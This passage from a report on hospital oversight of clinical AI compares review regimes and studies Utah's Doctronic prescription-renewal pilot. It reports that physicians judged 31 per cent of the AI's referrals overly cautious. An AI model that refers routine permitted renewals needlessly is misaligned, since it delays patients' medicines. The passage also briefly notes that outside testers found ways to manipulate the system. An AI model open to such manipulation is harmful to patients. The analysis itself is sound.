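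The drawbacks of review are the time it takes and the delay it can cause. At two minutes per case, 1,000 reviews take about 33 hours, or nearly seven hours for each of the five errors caught. Clinicians might prevent more harm by spending those hours examining patients. A renewal request can usually wait until the afternoon, but a patient with sepsis may deteriorate before a doctor reviews the alert.

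A hospital that drops individual review also loses the clinician who could explain why she made a particular decision. A physician in charge of the whole system will not have considered each patient. This loss cannot be quantified. If avoiding it is the hospital's main reason for keeping review, the policy should state that reason rather than rely on a claim that review catches errors.

Hospitals can often improve the balance by choosing which cases to review. Suppose the AI makes ten errors in 1,000 decisions, and six of them are among the 100 cases where its reported confidence is lowest. If the same reviewer examines only those 100, she catches three errors and adds about one, which leaves eight. Reviewing all 1,000 would leave 15. Similarly, in the MASAI trial, a second radiologist read only the highest-scoring scans.

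### Four ways to set the limit

A **uniform ban** on decisions by AI is the easiest rule to write and enforce. It suits hospitals that have no reliable figures on their tools, and decisions that are rare and serious. A medical staff might consider ending a surgeon's privileges once in several years, so a committee would save little time by delegating the decision and could never collect enough cases to test the software. But the ban would also apply to common, simple decisions. It would rule out the autonomous eye-screening systems described earlier, and could increase errors wherever the software is more accurate than the break-even rate.

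**Limits graded by risk** avoid that expense. A hospital could let software send appointment reminders and, with occasional checks, renew a stable patient's cholesterol drug, but require a doctor to decide on treatment for suspected sepsis. In credentialing, it could automate licence checks but have people interpret the results. The Federation of State Medical Boards grades tools by how closely they resemble medical practice, but a hospital should ask how badly a mistake could hurt someone, whether anyone would notice it in time, and whether they could reverse it. The hospital also has to grade each use separately, because the same risk score can be shown to a nurse or used to trigger an order automatically.

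In **sampled review**, the AI acts and clinicians check some of its decisions. This takes much less time than checking every decision and shows whether the error rate is changing, but it does not protect patients outside the sample. If 1,000 decisions include ten errors and clinicians check a random 100, they will see one error on average, and they may not recognise it. A hospital can also check the cases that look most dangerous, but it must count the random ones separately, because including the dangerous cases would make the overall error rate look higher than it is.

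**Staged autonomy** starts with a clinician approving every decision and reduces the checking as evidence accumulates. Of the four approaches, only this one is designed to produce the evidence needed for its next step. Its weakness is the test for moving to the next stage, because developers want their systems to pass and a short trial may contain none of the rare errors that matter most.

Software can also change between stages. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of one mammography program. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found by screening, compared with 87.1 per cent for the older one. Under MASAI's rule, that update would have changed which scans went to two radiologists. This update looks like an improvement, but another could make the software worse, so after any update a hospital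 should return to closer checking until it has tested the new version.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is running the best-known US test of staged autonomy. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Such a system would normally be illegal. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived the legal requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to its contract.

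A patient confirms that she is in Utah and asks for a renewal. The system reviews her prescription history and asks clinical questions, then either approves the renewal or passes the request to a physician. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed clinician originally prescribed the drug. It covers about 190 common medicines and excludes controlled drugs and injections. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* adds that Doctronic charges $4 per renewal and has malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

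The plan has three phases. In phase 1, a licensed practitioner must authorise every renewal. The company will check 10 per cent of cases in phase 2 and a random sample in phase 3. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found the pilot still in phase 1 after seven months, although early news reports had described a system that already worked without physicians. The results published so far therefore describe AI with full human review, not autonomous AI.

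During the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases. The first physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations and asked for more information about the rest, which went to a second physician. For 97 per cent of the recommendations, at least one of the two considered renewal appropriate. The AI also referred clinical questions to physicians, who judged 31 per cent of those referrals overly cautious.

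The review calculation can use these figures if we assume, generously, that the second physician was always right. Of every 100 recommended renewals, the first physician questioned nine. Three of those objections were sound and six were unnecessary, so review produced more mistakes than it corrected. But an unnecessary question usually just delays a prescription, while a bad renewal could seriously injure the patient, so the reviews may still have been worthwhile. The second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so nobody knows how many bad renewals the first physician approved.

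Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, although the state has started an independent review. The company can adjust the system to refer fewer patients unnecessarily, but this could let through more renewals that a physician should have stopped. After such a change, the five-month figures would no longer describe the system in use.

The original test for autonomy could also miss rare but dangerous errors. According to Becker's Hospital Review, physicians were to check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine before the AI handled that class alone. If a dangerous error occurs once in 1,000 renewals, there is a 78 per cent chance that 250 renewals contain none. Even if physicians found no errors in all 250, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.2 per cent. Doctronic also told regulators that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2 per cent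 of 500 urgent care cases, but the company reviewed those cases itself, and deciding whether to renew a drug is a different task.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found ways someone might manipulate the system, but the office considered harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Patients had mentioned advantages such as service at any hour and in several languages, but nobody had measured them.

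The state's medical licensing board is the pilot's most important critic. Eleven of its 14 members signed the April letter calling for the pilot's suspension, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In the letter, the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The two sides have since formed a joint working group. The board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, asked who would be liable if a renewal caused harm, according to Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026), which supports the pilot. An injured patient can claim against Doctronic's insurance, which resolves part of his question, but it is still unclear which person should have stopped the renewal.

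Another objection is that the AI lacks information. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the argument that, unlike a pharmacist, it cannot measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. This is a real limitation, but a doctor who approves a request from her inbox doesn't measure it either. The fair comparison is with how renewals happen now. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) uses that comparison to examine whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records.

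Utah has continued to expand its programme. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists further pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and notes that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. Their participation shows that hospitals are interested but is not evidence that the AI is safe.

A hospital could copy the order of Utah's phases and improve on the details. It should consult its medical staff before launch and have people outside the company judge the results. Physicians should also recheck a random sample of the renewals that the first reviewer approved, because errors missed in that review may otherwise go unnoticed.

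### What evidence should a hospital collect before it changes a rule?

A hospital can use published trials to decide which tools are worth testing, but it can't take its own values for *e*, *c* and *o* from them, because those values depend on its patients, its staff and how it has installed the software.

Penda's study offers a good method for measuring the AI's error rate. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran in "shadow mode", analysing their notes and recording the alerts it would have given without showing them. A hospital could run a new system this way for several months and compare its decisions with the clinicians'. Reviewers should judge both without knowing which came from the AI. For some patients, the reviewer should be someone who has examined them, because the Nigerian study found that notes alone can be misleading.

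Shadow mode also shows how often clinicians err now, which is the standard the AI has to beat. A hospital that compares AI with a perfect doctor will never relax a rule. The hospital should also record current delays, because an imperfect prescription renewal service may still help patients who would otherwise run out of tablets.

The hospital could measure how well clinicians review the AI's output by giving them old cases that include known AI errors. It should not plant errors in the care of real patients. The test should give clinicians only as much time as they have on the ward, and errors should be about as rare as they are in practice. Otherwise the test will overstate how vigilant they are.

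This takes more cases than most people expect. If reviewers find five errors in 500 decisions, the estimated error rate is 1 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.3 per cent. That interval includes the break-even rate in the illustrative calculation, so the hospital still would not know whether reviewing every case helps. With 20 errors in 2,000 decisions, the interval narrows to about 0.6 to 1.5 per cent. Small hospitals may have to pool their results, but each would still need to check that the software works for groups common among its patients.

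Before relaxing a rule, the hospital also needs to know how severe the remaining errors are, who will answer patients' questions, and who can stop the system at night. It should then track outcomes such as readmissions and bleeding, because AI can agree with physicians or produce better notes without improving patients' health.

A stricter rule needs evidence as well, since additional review can add errors and delay treatment. A serious injury is a good reason to suspend a tool at once, but the hospital should find out what went wrong before making the restriction permanent. In the earlier example of the old kidney result, repairing the data feed would probably protect patients better than stricter approval rules. The hospital should also check a tool when it is updated or used with a new group of patients, which is one reason Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to have vendors notify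 them of changes.

The hospital should set its thresholds before it sees the results. For prescription renewals, if more than 2 per cent of a random sample were wrong, or if one patient came to serious harm, the policy might return every request to a doctor until someone had found the cause.
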